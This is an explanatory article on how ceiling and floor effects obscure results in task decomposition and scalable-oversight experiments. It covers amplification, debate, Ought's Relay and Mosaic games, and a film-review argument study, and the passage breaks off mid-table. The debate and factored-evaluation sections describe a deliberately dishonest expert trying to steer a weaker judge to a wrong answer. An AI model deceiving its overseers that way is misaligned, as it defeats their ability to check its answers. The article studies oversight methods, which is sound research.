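# Ceiling and floor effects in task decomposition experiments

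## How a ceiling or a floor hides a difference

Task decomposition means splitting a hard question into smaller pieces, giving the pieces to separate workers (people or AI models), and combining their results. AI safety researchers have run experiments since 2017 to see how well it works. A typical experiment compares the score of workers who follow a protocol (the rules for dividing the work and reaching an answer) with an unaided baseline (the score of one worker who answers alone).

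Sometimes the two scores come out the same only because the questions are too easy or too hard. If the lone worker already answers nearly all of them correctly, the protocol has little room to do better, which is a ceiling effect. If no arrangement of workers can answer them, both scores are at the bottom of the scale, which is a floor effect. Either way, the researchers learn almost nothing about the protocol.

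### Why researchers split up questions

Researchers are interested in decomposition because people train AI systems partly by judging what the systems produce, and that stops working once the output is too complicated to judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe tasks such as setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network as "beyond human scale". In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The hope is that people can combine many small judgments they are able to make into a large one they could not make directly.

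Amplification means combining many calls to a weak but trusted worker to answer harder questions than one call can. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person receives a question, thinks of useful subquestions, passes each one to a copy of an AI model, and composes an answer from the replies. The model then learns to imitate the team's answers, so the copies in the next round are slightly better and the team can take on slightly harder questions.

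In a debate, two informed parties argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and one of its examples shows how debate breaks up a question. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, far too many for the judge to count. If the total is false and the debater must also state the count for the lower half of the range, then the count for at least one half must be false. The opponent points to that half, then to a quarter, and so on, until the two disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

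Both ideas depend on the pieces being easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this the condition for decomposition to be useful, and leaves open how far AI alignment research meets it. People run experiments because arguments alone won't settle that question.

### The basic experiment

Researchers take questions whose answers they know, have workers answer them both alone and under the protocol, and subtract one score from the other. Irving and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. Their judge, a small image classifier, reached 59.4% accuracy from six pixels of an image, and 88.9% when the six pixels were chosen in a debate. Bowman and colleagues made a similar comparison, though their participants followed no fixed scheme for splitting questions up. People answered 57.2% of four-option exam questions correctly alone, and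 75.4% when they could consult a chat model.

It helps to use the same questions in both conditions. In *Tips for Designing Factorial Experiments*, part of a textbook on experimental methods in AI, Cohen (1995) points out that if the conditions use different problems, one may get the easier ones by luck.

The same textbook has a good example of a ceiling. In *Ceiling and Floor Effects* (1995), Cohen describes Phoenix, a program that plans how bulldozers contain simulated fires. The average fire takes 20 hours, and a new scheduling algorithm saves 30 minutes. No scheduler can shorten 19 of those hours, which are spent noticing the fire (2 hours), choosing a plan (1), driving there (4), and cutting two stretches of fireline (12). The best possible scheduler would save one hour, so the new one achieves half of the possible saving.

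Cohen concludes that ceilings and floors come from badly chosen test problems. The old scheduler was within an hour of the best possible time on these fires, but that doesn't make it a good scheduler, because it might do much worse on other fires.

Headroom is the gap between the baseline's score and the highest attainable score. Phoenix had one hour of headroom. On a test made of separate questions, one can count the headroom.

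### Three groups of questions

The questions on a test fall into three groups. A lone worker solves the easy ones, a share *e* of the test. No method solves the hardest ones, a share *h*. The remaining share, *m* = 1 − *e* − *h*, is movable, meaning that the lone worker gets these questions wrong but the protocol could get them right.

Suppose the protocol solves a share *g* of the movable questions. It may also do damage, because a subanswer can be wrong, context can go missing between workers, or a persuasive debater can talk the judge out of the right answer. Say it spoils a share *l* of the easy questions. Then:

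- baseline score = *e*
- protocol score = *e* − *el* + *mg*
- measured gain = *mg* − *el*

Suppose a test has 200 questions, of which 140 are easy, 40 are out of reach and 20 are movable. The baseline solves only the easy ones, so it scores 70%. A protocol that solves half the movable questions gets 10 more right, which adds 5 percentage points. If it also gets five of the easy questions wrong, the gain drops to 2.5 points, or five questions, which chance could easily produce. Even a protocol that solved every movable question and got every easy one right would add only 10 points.

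So a protocol that solves half of the questions it could possibly have solved gains 2.5 points on this test. The same protocol's gain would be very different on other tests. The table keeps its two rates fixed (it solves half the movable questions and spoils one easy question in 28) and changes only the mix of questions.

| Mix of 200 questions | Easy | Out of reach | Movable | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
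| Mostly easy | 180 | 10 | 10 | −0.7 points |
| The worked example | 140 | 40 | 20 | +2.5 points |
| Half movable | 60 | 40 | 100 | +23.9 points |
| Mostly out of reach | 10 | 180 | 10 | +2.3 points |

On the mostly easy test, the protocol appears to do slight harm. There are 18 easy questions for every movable one, so spoiling even a few of them cancels the benefit. The break-even point is *l* = *mg*/*e*. In the worked example, a protocol that solves half the movable questions gains nothing once it spoils about 7% of the easy ones.

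In practice, *g* and *l* will probably change from one test to another, because harder questions also tend to be harder to split up. The table isolates one cause, but in a real comparison several would change together.

Questions that everyone gets right, or everyone gets wrong, are of little use in other kinds of testing too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 AI models to 20,986 test items. Before fitting their statistical model, they removed 1,685 items on which every text-generating model had given the same answer, because those items can't distinguish between models.

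Researchers can't read *m* off the baseline. A baseline of 70% seems to leave 30 points to gain, but in the worked example only 10 can be gained. One rough remedy is to look at what at least one method gets right. Cohen (1995), in *Bounding Performance*, discusses a comparison between C4, an elaborate program that learns to classify things, and 1R\*, a very simple one that uses only the most informative feature. *Ceiling Effects*, a slide from the University of St Andrews, gives their average scores as 85.9% for C4 and 83.8% for 1R\*. Taking the better program's score on each data set raises the average to 87.4%. If that is about the best any program can do, 1R\* left 3.6 points to gain, and C4 gained 2.1 of them.

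Cohen saw two explanations that fit the scores. The data sets may be typical of the world's classification tasks, in which case elaborate programs really are worth only a couple of points. Or the data sets may be too easy, and the gap would widen on harder ones. The 87.4% is itself a guess. It may be too low, because a third program might beat both of these, or too high, because picking the better of two noisy scores pushes the estimate up.

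The three-group picture also assumes that a worker either always or never solves a given question, but real workers are less consistent. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of 49 problems in condensed matter theory. It averaged 87.2% per attempt but solved 98.0% of the problems at least once. A worker alone will therefore solve some questions that look movable on a second attempt, without any protocol.

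### Guessing

Many oversight experiments use multiple-choice questions, because they are easy to mark. This shrinks every gain, since a worker who doesn't know the answer still gets some questions right by luck. Suppose a worker truly knows a share *t* of the answers and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. The expected score is

*s* = *t* + (1 − *t*)/*k*

and an increase in *t* raises the score by only (1 − 1/*k*) times as much. With two options, 10 more points of questions truly known show as 5. With four options they show as 7.5.

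If the 200 questions in the worked example had two options each, the lone worker would know 140 answers and guess on the other 60, getting about 30 of those right, for a score of 85%. The perfect protocol would get 160 right without guessing and about 20 of the other 40 by guessing, for a score of 90%. Guessing would therefore cut the headroom from an already modest 10 points to 5 and make the baseline look closer to perfect than it is.

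Solving the formula for *t* gives an estimate of what the workers knew: *t* = (*s* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*). With two options, a score of 85% becomes 70% again. This puts the gain back on the right scale, but it multiplies the noise by the same factor, so a small difference is no easier to detect.

Blind guessing is also a simplification. People rule out silly options and then guess among the rest, which lifts them above 1/*k*. An attractive wrong option can also drag them below it. Land and Bikel allow for this in their model, which comes from educational testing. The chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers an item correctly is

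*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The number *c* is a lower limit for the worst test-takers, and *d* is an upper limit for the best. Land and Bikel start with *c* at the guessing rate, 1/2 or 1/4, and later let it vary item by item. All improvement has to fit into the band between *c* and *d*. Guessing raises the bottom of that band, and a wrong answer key lowers the top.

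### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless worker will score about 95%. On open-ended questions, this shrinks a protocol's measured gain by about 5%, provided the errors are spread evenly. On two-option questions, the gain shrinks by about 10%, because a wrong key also gives credit for the wrong answer. If a share *w* of the keys is wrong, the measured gain on these questions is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2*w*.

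When researchers try to escape a ceiling by keeping only the questions that the baseline failed, they raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 10 of 200 open-ended questions have wrong keys, a worker who knows 90% of the answers will fail 20 questions from ignorance and about 9 more because the key is wrong. About 10 of these 29 questions have wrong keys, so the filter has raised their share from 5% to about a third. A protocol can improve the score on those questions only by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

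Real tests behave much like this. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks (standard test sets for AI models) that the field regarded as solved. For most of the fifteen, bad questions or bad labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. These flaws had obscured genuine mistakes, and on most of the cleaned-up sets, no model reached 100%.

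Harder benchmarks are no safer, because fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 as originally written, repaired another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version. On items with a faulty question or answer, the increase was 30 to 40 points, which means much of the apparent headroom on those items came from the errors.

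Comparing stronger and weaker models is an easy way to look for wrong answer keys, because stronger models agree with the key more often on a sound question. Land and Bikel looked for questions with the opposite pattern, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious were judged mislabelled. A language model supplied most of those verdicts by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so the check isn't fully independent. It would still be sensible to run this comparison before blaming a protocol for its failures.

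### The same improvement looks smaller near the top

The same improvement in the odds of a right answer adds fewer percentage points near either end of the scale than in the middle. Going from 75% to 80% accuracy raises the odds from 3 right answers per wrong one to 4, an increase of a third. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and raising them by a third gives 12 to 1, or 92.3%, a gain of 2.3 points instead of 5. The same increase in odds adds 7.1 points from 50%, but only 0.7 from 97% and 1.6 from 5%.

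A score can't go above 100% or below 0%, so the same influence must move it less and less as it nears either limit. Šimkovic and colleagues base their formal definition of ceiling and floor effects on this in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (2019). They adapt the method physicists use to add speeds, which can't exceed the speed of light. The method converts the bounded scale to an unbounded one, adds the values there, and converts the result back. For test scores, a common unbounded scale is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A small step on that scale moves the score *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times the size of the step. The multiplier is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.19 at 75% and 0.09 at 90%.

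This matters most when someone compares gains across tests. If a protocol adds 5 points on a hard test and 2.3 on an easy one, the difference may come entirely from the scale, so it doesn't show that decomposition suits hard questions better. In their simulations, Šimkovic and colleagues found that estimates of the difference between groups generally became more biased and less certain as scores clustered closer to a limit. Converting the scores to a suitable unbounded scale first often helped, but only when the conversion matched how the data were generated.

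Odds are an imperfect scale for this comparison, because a protocol may not multiply them by a constant. For example, a protocol that fixes half of all errors raises accuracy from 75% to 87.5% or from 90% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by 2.33 in the first case and 2.11 in the second. But whether a protocol multiplies the odds by a constant or fixes a constant share of errors, the gain in percentage points shrinks as the baseline rises toward 100%, and the experiment becomes harder to interpret.

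### A baseline at chance, and both arms at chance

Unaided judges who score 50% on a two-option test are doing no better than chance. This baseline is useful in a task decomposition experiment because hardly any questions are easy, so the protocol can do little harm. It also leaves the whole range from 50% to 100% to show an effect. Researchers often work to get a baseline this low.

It becomes a floor effect when the protocol also scores 50%. With *e* near zero, the gain is *mg* (or half of it, after guessing). The gain can be zero because *g* is zero, meaning the protocol won none of the questions that could be won, which is evidence against it. The gain can also be zero because *m* is zero, meaning none of the questions could be won. Both cases produce the same pair of scores.

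Researchers need a third measurement to tell them apart, taken from someone who has everything needed to answer. Bowman and colleagues list such estimates from published work beside their own results, including 90.0% for experts on the exam questions and 93.5% on a set of reading-comprehension questions. With this measurement, a null result (no detected difference between the arms) can't be blamed on unanswerable questions, though the protocol, the workers or the time they had might still be at fault. Cohen's *Tips for Designing Factorial Experiments* warns that it is much easier to fail to demonstrate an influence than to demonstrate one, and that warning applies fully when the third measurement is missing.

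### Where floors and ceilings come from

The obvious source of a ceiling is the task, since questions that were hard when an experimenter picked them may be easy by the time the experiment runs, at least when the workers are AI models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 with high or very high saturation, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close together to tell apart reliably. The paper distinguishes true saturation, where scores bunch near the top of what seems attainable, from stagnation, where they bunch lower down and a new kind of model may yet spread them out. Its index measures only the bunching, so some of the 29 could be stagnant, which would be close to a floor effect and call for the opposite remedy.

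This has made it difficult to choose a test for a debate experiment. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal surveyed the available benchmarks in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and found most of them "either saturated or noisily labeled".

Workers who answer subquestions poorly can produce a floor even on a reasonable task. At the start of the training that Christiano and colleagues describe, the model answers at random, so a person who asks it good subquestions gets useless replies. Testing decomposition at that point would show no benefit, however well the person had split up the question. Debate has a similar problem when the debaters know hardly more than the judge, because they have little to pass on. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists too small a gap between debaters and judges as a possible reason for its mixed results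 with AI judges.

Able workers cause ceilings. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of their two tasks, and in each group one person did far better alone than the rest (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the reading questions). They left both out of the results, since people who hardly need help can't show whether help works. They acknowledge that this creates a selection effect, which makes it harder to notice cases where the help is useless.

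A time limit can remove a ceiling effect or create a floor effect. The reading questions in the same study concern stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes. This limit made an easy task hard enough that people alone scored 48.6% and people with a model scored 76.8%. But splitting up a question, writing instructions for strangers and reading their replies also take time. A limit short enough to keep a lone worker's score below the ceiling may leave a team no chance of finishing, and then both arms score near the floor.

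Scoring is the least visible source of ceiling and floor effects. Some tests give no credit for partial success. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, an answer counts only if every cell matches, so a protocol that improved workers' answers from very poor to nearly right would not raise their scores. Sometimes correct answers are marked wrong. Ansari and colleagues had physicists check the apparent failures of leading models on six physics benchmarks. One automatic marker had given zero to an answer of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is equal.

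On another of the six, PRISM-Physics, three leading models had scored between 7.5% and 13%. After the physicists fixed the marking and removed flawed questions, the same three scored between 85% and 95%. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, since 26 of the 100 questions were removed. The physicists also reviewed only questions on which one model had failed every attempt, so they couldn't catch answer keys that wrongly gave it credit. Even so, a researcher who had chosen PRISM-Physics because its low scores suggested headroom would have been testing a protocol on questions that a model could mostly answer alone.

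## 2017 to 2019: Relay programming and task trees that did not finish

In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris proposed relay programming, a game in which a team solves a hard programming problem without anyone working on it for more than ten minutes. The first player receives the problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. New players keep taking over until somebody has the answer. Shlegeris got the idea from Paul Christiano's blog posts on amplification.

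Shlegeris's sample problem came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes. For comparison, 41063625 is a cube, and rearranging its digits gives two other cubes. Shlegeris picked this puzzle because he didn't expect to get far in ten minutes but was 75% confident he would solve it in five hours.

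This was an early attempt to avoid both a ceiling and a floor. If no single player can solve a puzzle in ten minutes, a team that solves it must have gained something from dividing the work. A team's failure can't be blamed on an impossible puzzle if one player could solve it in five hours. Shlegeris also saw that some tasks would make the game unfair. He doubted that any number of ten-minute players could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation software. But he would also need a long time to do it alone, so a team's failure would show little about the effect of dividing the work.

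The five-hour figure is the weak part of the rule. Thirty ten-minute turns add up to five hours, but each new player spends part of the turn reading the previous notes and writing notes for the next player. Before anyone had played, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would be more than 50 times slower than one person on the cube puzzle. At that rate, a puzzle that takes one person five hours would take a relay more than 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players. A puzzle could therefore satisfy Shlegeris's rule and still need far more players than he could recruit.

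Shlegeris suggested starting with something much easier, meant to take 45 minutes. Shah thought that was more realistic, though he could imagine the fifth player ignoring everyone's notes and simply working out the answer.

### Forty puzzles and four solutions

Ought, a non-profit that researches AI alignment, ran the game from September to November 2018 under the name Relay. Ben Goldhaber led the project, and he and Owain Evans described it in a post. The *Ought* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the later argument took place, dates the post to July 2020.

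The 103 programmers who volunteered each had ten minutes with a shared notes document and code editor. A relay ended when somebody computed the answer that Project Euler accepts. The volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles, only 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and they solved four.

Some of the failures were close. On one puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by about 0.00000001, which still counted as unsolved. The longest chain, with 41 players, also made a lot of progress, but one line of its code set the first digit of a number incorrectly. The mistake was still in the code when it reached the last player, and it is probably why the team didn't solve the puzzle. To find it, a player would have had to understand a large program in ten minutes.

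A report that Ought published soon after the experiment gives slightly lower totals of 98 users and 47 hours. It counts 281 attempts, or about seven ten-minute turns per puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle, and they expected the relay to be much slower. The average relay therefore had about as much time as a lone player would have needed, with almost none left for reading and writing notes. Fifteen of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts, or 40 minutes at most, and many of these relays stopped before they had a fair chance of solving the puzzle.

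The figure of 20 to 90 minutes is also only an estimate. Ought didn't give the same puzzles to people working alone, so nobody knows how many of the 40 they would have solved. Ought acknowledged that some of the volunteers couldn't have solved these puzzles even without a time limit, so a relay might have failed because of the ten-minute turns or because of the volunteers' ability.

The four successes are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Every turn is a new chance for somebody to solve the puzzle alone. If each player had only a 1.5% chance of doing so within ten minutes, 281 turns would produce about four solutions without any cooperation. On one solved puzzle, the players did visibly build on each other's code. But without knowing what one player could do in ten minutes, it's impossible to say how many of the four solutions came from dividing the work.

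Inexperience was another problem. Doing well in a relay means resisting the urge to make as much progress as possible, and leaving the puzzle in a better state for the next person. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this, but the average user made fewer than three, and most made fewer than the average because a small group did much of the work. The players were also mostly strangers, so they couldn't be confident that earlier code was free of bugs. Ought began running relays with regular teams to deal with these problems.

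Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient at Project Euler puzzles than people working in the usual way. They said "probably" because they hadn't compared the two rigorously. When a reader asked what they had learned from Relay about the larger scientific question, Goldhaber replied that there wasn't much to conclude. The groups had found the puzzles hard, possibly because of the choice of puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software. He felt he had learned more about designing tools for this kind of work.

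### Reading questions that outlasted the hour

In the same period, Ought tested a more structured kind of decomposition with software called Mosaic. A participant saw one question at a time, with any accompanying text, and could either answer it or break it into subquestions for other people. The questions formed a tree with the original at the root. This is factored generation, in which the pieces together produce the answer.

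Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most sessions, participants had about 90 seconds per question or subquestion.

Someone working alone could answer one of these questions in 5 to 10 minutes, but the group needed at least one to two hours, and most of the trees were still unfinished when the session ended. Ought thought its participants could have answered many or all of the questions with more time. If so, the low score was a floor effect caused by the length of the session.

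Taking one to two hours instead of 5 to 10 minutes is a slowdown of roughly 12 times. Relay was a different task with different rules, so its slowdown may have been larger or smaller, but even a much smaller one would have prevented relays from solving most of the puzzles. The table shows how many ten-minute turns a relay would need, given the time a lone player would take.

| Time for a lone player | No slowdown | 3 times slower | 12 times slower |
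|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2 turns | 6 turns | 24 turns |
| 45 minutes | 5 turns | 14 turns | 54 turns |
| 90 minutes | 9 turns | 27 turns | 108 turns |

Relays averaged seven turns, so one that was three times slower than a lone player could finish only the easiest puzzles. At 12 times slower, even the chain of 41 players would have been too short to finish a 45-minute puzzle. To learn whether relays work at all, Ought would have had to use far fewer puzzles and put far more people on each.

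One of two remedies Ought tried in Mosaic was to limit how much text people could read and write, to around 400 characters, instead of how long they could think. The 90-second time limit forced people to split up the questions, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the task harder than necessary.

The other remedy was to use oracles, Ought's term for people with the full background and unlimited time. They answered the subquestions that seemed least informative, so other participants could spend their time on the interesting ones. This makes a tree much smaller, but the result depends on the experimenters' judgement. If an oracle answers a subquestion that looked easy to split up but wasn't, the tree will finish and the experimenters will miss a failure.

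After the seven sessions, Ought described decomposition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and suspected that it hadn't yet reached the really difficult part.

### Why Ought stopped building answers from pieces

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, in which people split up the work of checking an answer that someone else has produced. Ought's example was a question about which words in a sentence are nouns. Participants in factored generation have to list the nouns, while those in factored evaluation only have to decide which of two proposed answers is better.

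The switch was partly a response to the size of the trees, because Ought had found that any interestingly complex task needed an extremely large one. Oracles could stand in for whole branches, but then somebody had to choose which branches the participants would work through. The most demanding way to choose is to let an opponent pick the branch where decomposition is most likely to fail. This makes the experiment close to factored evaluation, because one side defends an answer and the other looks for its weakest part.

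The other reasons had little to do with whether factored generation works. If experts or AI models can already produce good answers, those answers don't need to be rebuilt from small pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a completed Sudoku. And a model that learns by imitation will never copy its examples perfectly, so its trainers need a way to tell which of its attempts are better. Factored evaluation provides that, while factored generation only provides more examples to copy. Ought thought real systems would probably use both. The switch shows that factored generation was expensive to test and less useful for training, but it doesn't show that people can't do it.

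Checking answers also produced large trees. In Ought's new experiments, a judge who could read only 650 characters of a longer text had to choose between two experts' answers about it, and could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who chose between two answers in the same way. One tree ran for over two months without reaching an answer at the root. It had grown to 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked through 195 assignments.

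A tree can reach that size in only a few levels. If every judge asks all six questions, the first level has six subquestions and the second has 36, for a total of 42. A third level would add 216. Real trees are less regular because judges can stop early, but a few extra levels can still turn an afternoon's work into months of work.

Unfinished trees are hard to score. Counting them as failures pushes the protocol's score towards zero, even if every step so far was sound. Leaving them out biases the results, because the trees that finish tend to be the ones with easy questions, which a lone worker is also most likely to answer well. Ought changed the game so that the trees would finish. In the new version, the two experts agreed on a single path to explore and conceded to each other everywhere else, so the work grew with the depth of the tree instead of multiplying at every level.

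Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, later wrote that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to split it up. The team had considered essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasting. When an experiment failed, he wrote, it was hard to tell whether the method didn't work or whether a simpler task would have been a better test. He thought this made the findings brittle, and suspected that many alignment researchers underrate the problem.

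### Amplification with the decompositions supplied

Christiano and colleagues avoided these difficulties in their amplification experiments, published in October 2018, by using no human participants. A fixed algorithm split up the questions, and a neural network answered the subquestions. The five tasks were small problems in mathematics and computing, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points.

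In one task, the model is given a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and has to work out where an item ends up after many moves. To answer a question about 40 moves, the algorithm queries the model for the item's position after 20 moves, and then for the position of an item starting from there after another 20. It combines the two replies into an answer, which the model learns to imitate. Questions about 20 moves depend in the same way on questions about 10, and so on down to two moves, which the algorithm can look up directly. The model therefore learns to answer short questions first and then longer ones, without ever seeing the correct answers to the long ones.

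Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which trains the same kind of network on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly but used about twice as much computation per question. Depending on the task, it needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm that splits up questions, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

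The goal was for amplification to match supervised learning, so the tie between them doesn't suggest that a ceiling hid a difference, as ties often do. Supervised learning had the correct answers, so it represented the best result anyone could hope for rather than an unaided baseline. The model began by answering at random, and amplification closed nearly all of the large gap between those two points. This is good evidence that a model can learn a task from decompositions alone, even though the answers it imitates keep changing as it improves.

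The tie can't show that amplification succeeds where direct training fails, because direct training succeeded on all five tasks. Amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers, but this limitation was hard to avoid. Researchers need tasks with known answers to check the results, and they can also use those answers to train a model directly.

Christiano and colleagues chose tasks with decompositions they already knew would work. This removed the risk of a floor effect, but it also removed the need to find good ways to split up questions, which Ought's volunteers had found difficult. The researchers say their experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

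The paper also sets a much lower bar for success than Relay's organisers had in mind when they wondered about efficiency. For amplification, it's enough for ten copies of a model working together to do 10% better than one copy, even though that is inefficient. By this standard, a relay that takes 12 times as long as a lone worker could still be useful, provided it eventually gets better answers than one ten-minute worker.

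But a 10% improvement is very hard to see near a floor. If single ten-minute players would have solved four of Ought's 40 puzzles, a relay 10% better would have solved 4.4. The results would have looked the same whether relay had the small advantage that amplification needs or no advantage at all.

### The argument over what Relay showed

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth cited Relay as evidence against the whole approach, in a post he labelled deliberately one-sided. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows how badly people split up intellectual work, and that Relay failed as this experience would predict. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one most of the time, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle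 in a single turn.

If that account is right, it weakens both the experiment and the case for decomposition. A puzzle that one player can finish in a single turn is too easy for that player, and the relay's success on it does not come from relaying. Shah had imagined this situation before the first game.

Another participant gave a more mixed account. Some puzzles came with a ten-page document that took the entire ten minutes to read. Others came with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle. This player felt most useful on those turns. Both participants found catching up slow, but the second account suggests that the time needed depended a lot on how earlier players had left the work.

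One commenter replied to Wentworth that Relay had tested an extreme division of labour. People can clearly work together on projects too big for any one of them, but the overhead grows as the pieces get smaller. On this view, Ought had found one point at which the pieces were too small and the process too unstructured. The commenter suggested separate stages for planning, building and fitting the parts together, with failed parts going back to the planners. Relay had none of this structure unless the players invented it during their ten minutes.

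This seems a fair objection to using Relay as a general verdict, but it is less helpful as a defence of amplification, which depends on small pieces. Wentworth made a similar point to another critic, who had argued that large companies prove people can divide work. He agreed that a hundred people get more done than one, but asked whether they can do it without anyone doing a large share of the thinking.

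Shah objected to the kind of experiment Ought was running. In an earlier discussion, he had said that Ought tended to try experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than ones whose failure would count strongly against decomposition. This was why Ought talked about challenges as ambitious as getting people who hadn't read a textbook to solve its hardest exercise, each working only briefly. Few people expected that to work with a small team, so failure would not be surprising.

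A failure in a very demanding experiment can be much weaker evidence than a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there's a 50% chance that decomposition works in general, and that the experiment would fail 90% of the time even if decomposition works and 98% of the time if it doesn't. A failure should lower that person's estimate only to 48%, while a success should raise it to 83%. Shah had predicted Relay's difficulties while remaining fairly hopeful about amplification, so for him the result was close to uninformative.

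Shah also argued that the systems amplification is meant to build differ from human teams. Copies of one AI model would have fewer conflicting interests, and once people had worked out a good way for the copies to cooperate, every copy could use it, whereas each new employee in a human organisation has to learn it. Wentworth accepted this last point, but thought it should lead to more experiments in which people practise an elaborate protocol. He was not persuaded by the argument that a system of copies could be vastly larger than any company, since in his experience organisations get worse as they grow.

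The underlying disagreement is about how much decomposition has to achieve. Christiano and colleagues need a team of copies to do slightly better than one copy, again and again. Wentworth thinks the approach fails if solving alignment involves even one essential problem that people can't split up without missing something crucial. Both could be right, because a team can do better on average and still get stuck on the problem that matters most. Relay can't settle either question, because it didn't measure how much better a team does than one ten-minute player, and most of its 40 puzzles had too few turns to show whether people could split them up. Wentworth's case therefore rests mainly on what he has seen in companies.

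## 2019 to 2021: Factored evaluation and the first tests with language models

Relay had no unaided baseline. In its next experiments, Ought hid the text that the questions were about, which lowered the baseline to the level of guessing. Anyone who reads a short review can say what the reviewer thought, so showing the text would have left no room for a protocol to help.

Ought's 2019 game, which limited judges to 650 characters, used album reviews from the music site Pitchfork as its texts. A typical question was what the reviewer thought of the album. One of the two experts was honest, and the other tried to make a plausible wrong answer win. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from, so the judge had a few facts to rely on.

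An uninformed judge would be right half the time, so the game had plenty of headroom. But its trees were slow to finish, and Ought reported only that it hadn't yet shown the method worked reliably.

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many of the participants' tactics were specific to the game's rules or to album reviews. Ordinary mistakes also affected the results, since a judge who misread a sentence could let the malicious expert win. Ought decided to devise strategies itself, test them on small trees first, and give each subtask to several people.

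### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In January 2020, Ought published the results of a simpler experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and colleagues. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and in both cases built an argument for it. A second expert read the review and added rebuttals, which could only be quotations from the text.

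Each argument came in three versions:

- depth 0: the claim alone
- depth 1: the claim, with quotes for and against it
- depth 2: the claim, subclaims that support it, and quotes for and against each step

Each judge saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. At depth 2, where arguments had 4.2 steps on average, some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. In most versions of debate, by contrast, the judge sees the whole exchange before deciding.

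Ought collected 2,722 of these judgments, with at least four people judging each step. It then took a percentile of the judgments on each step. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if its percentile value was above a chosen threshold. Finally, Ought applied a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim as true only if every step passes.

The rule is based on the idea that an argument for a false claim must contain at least one bad step, so judges only need to catch one. But the rule can also lead them to reject true claims. If judges pass each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others, a sound five-step argument passes only 59% of the time. Adding steps gives judges more chances to catch a false claim but also more chances to reject a true one, so a deeper tree isn't necessarily more accurate.

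### A baseline at chance and three fitted scores

Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% that it was true, for true and false claims alike. When Ought made them choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. That is below half, but random guessing would do as badly or worse about 8% of the time. The participants evidently couldn't rely on the wording of the claims or on what they already knew about the films.

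For each depth, Ought then chose the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. It set this minimum because its priority was to avoid accepting false claims.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
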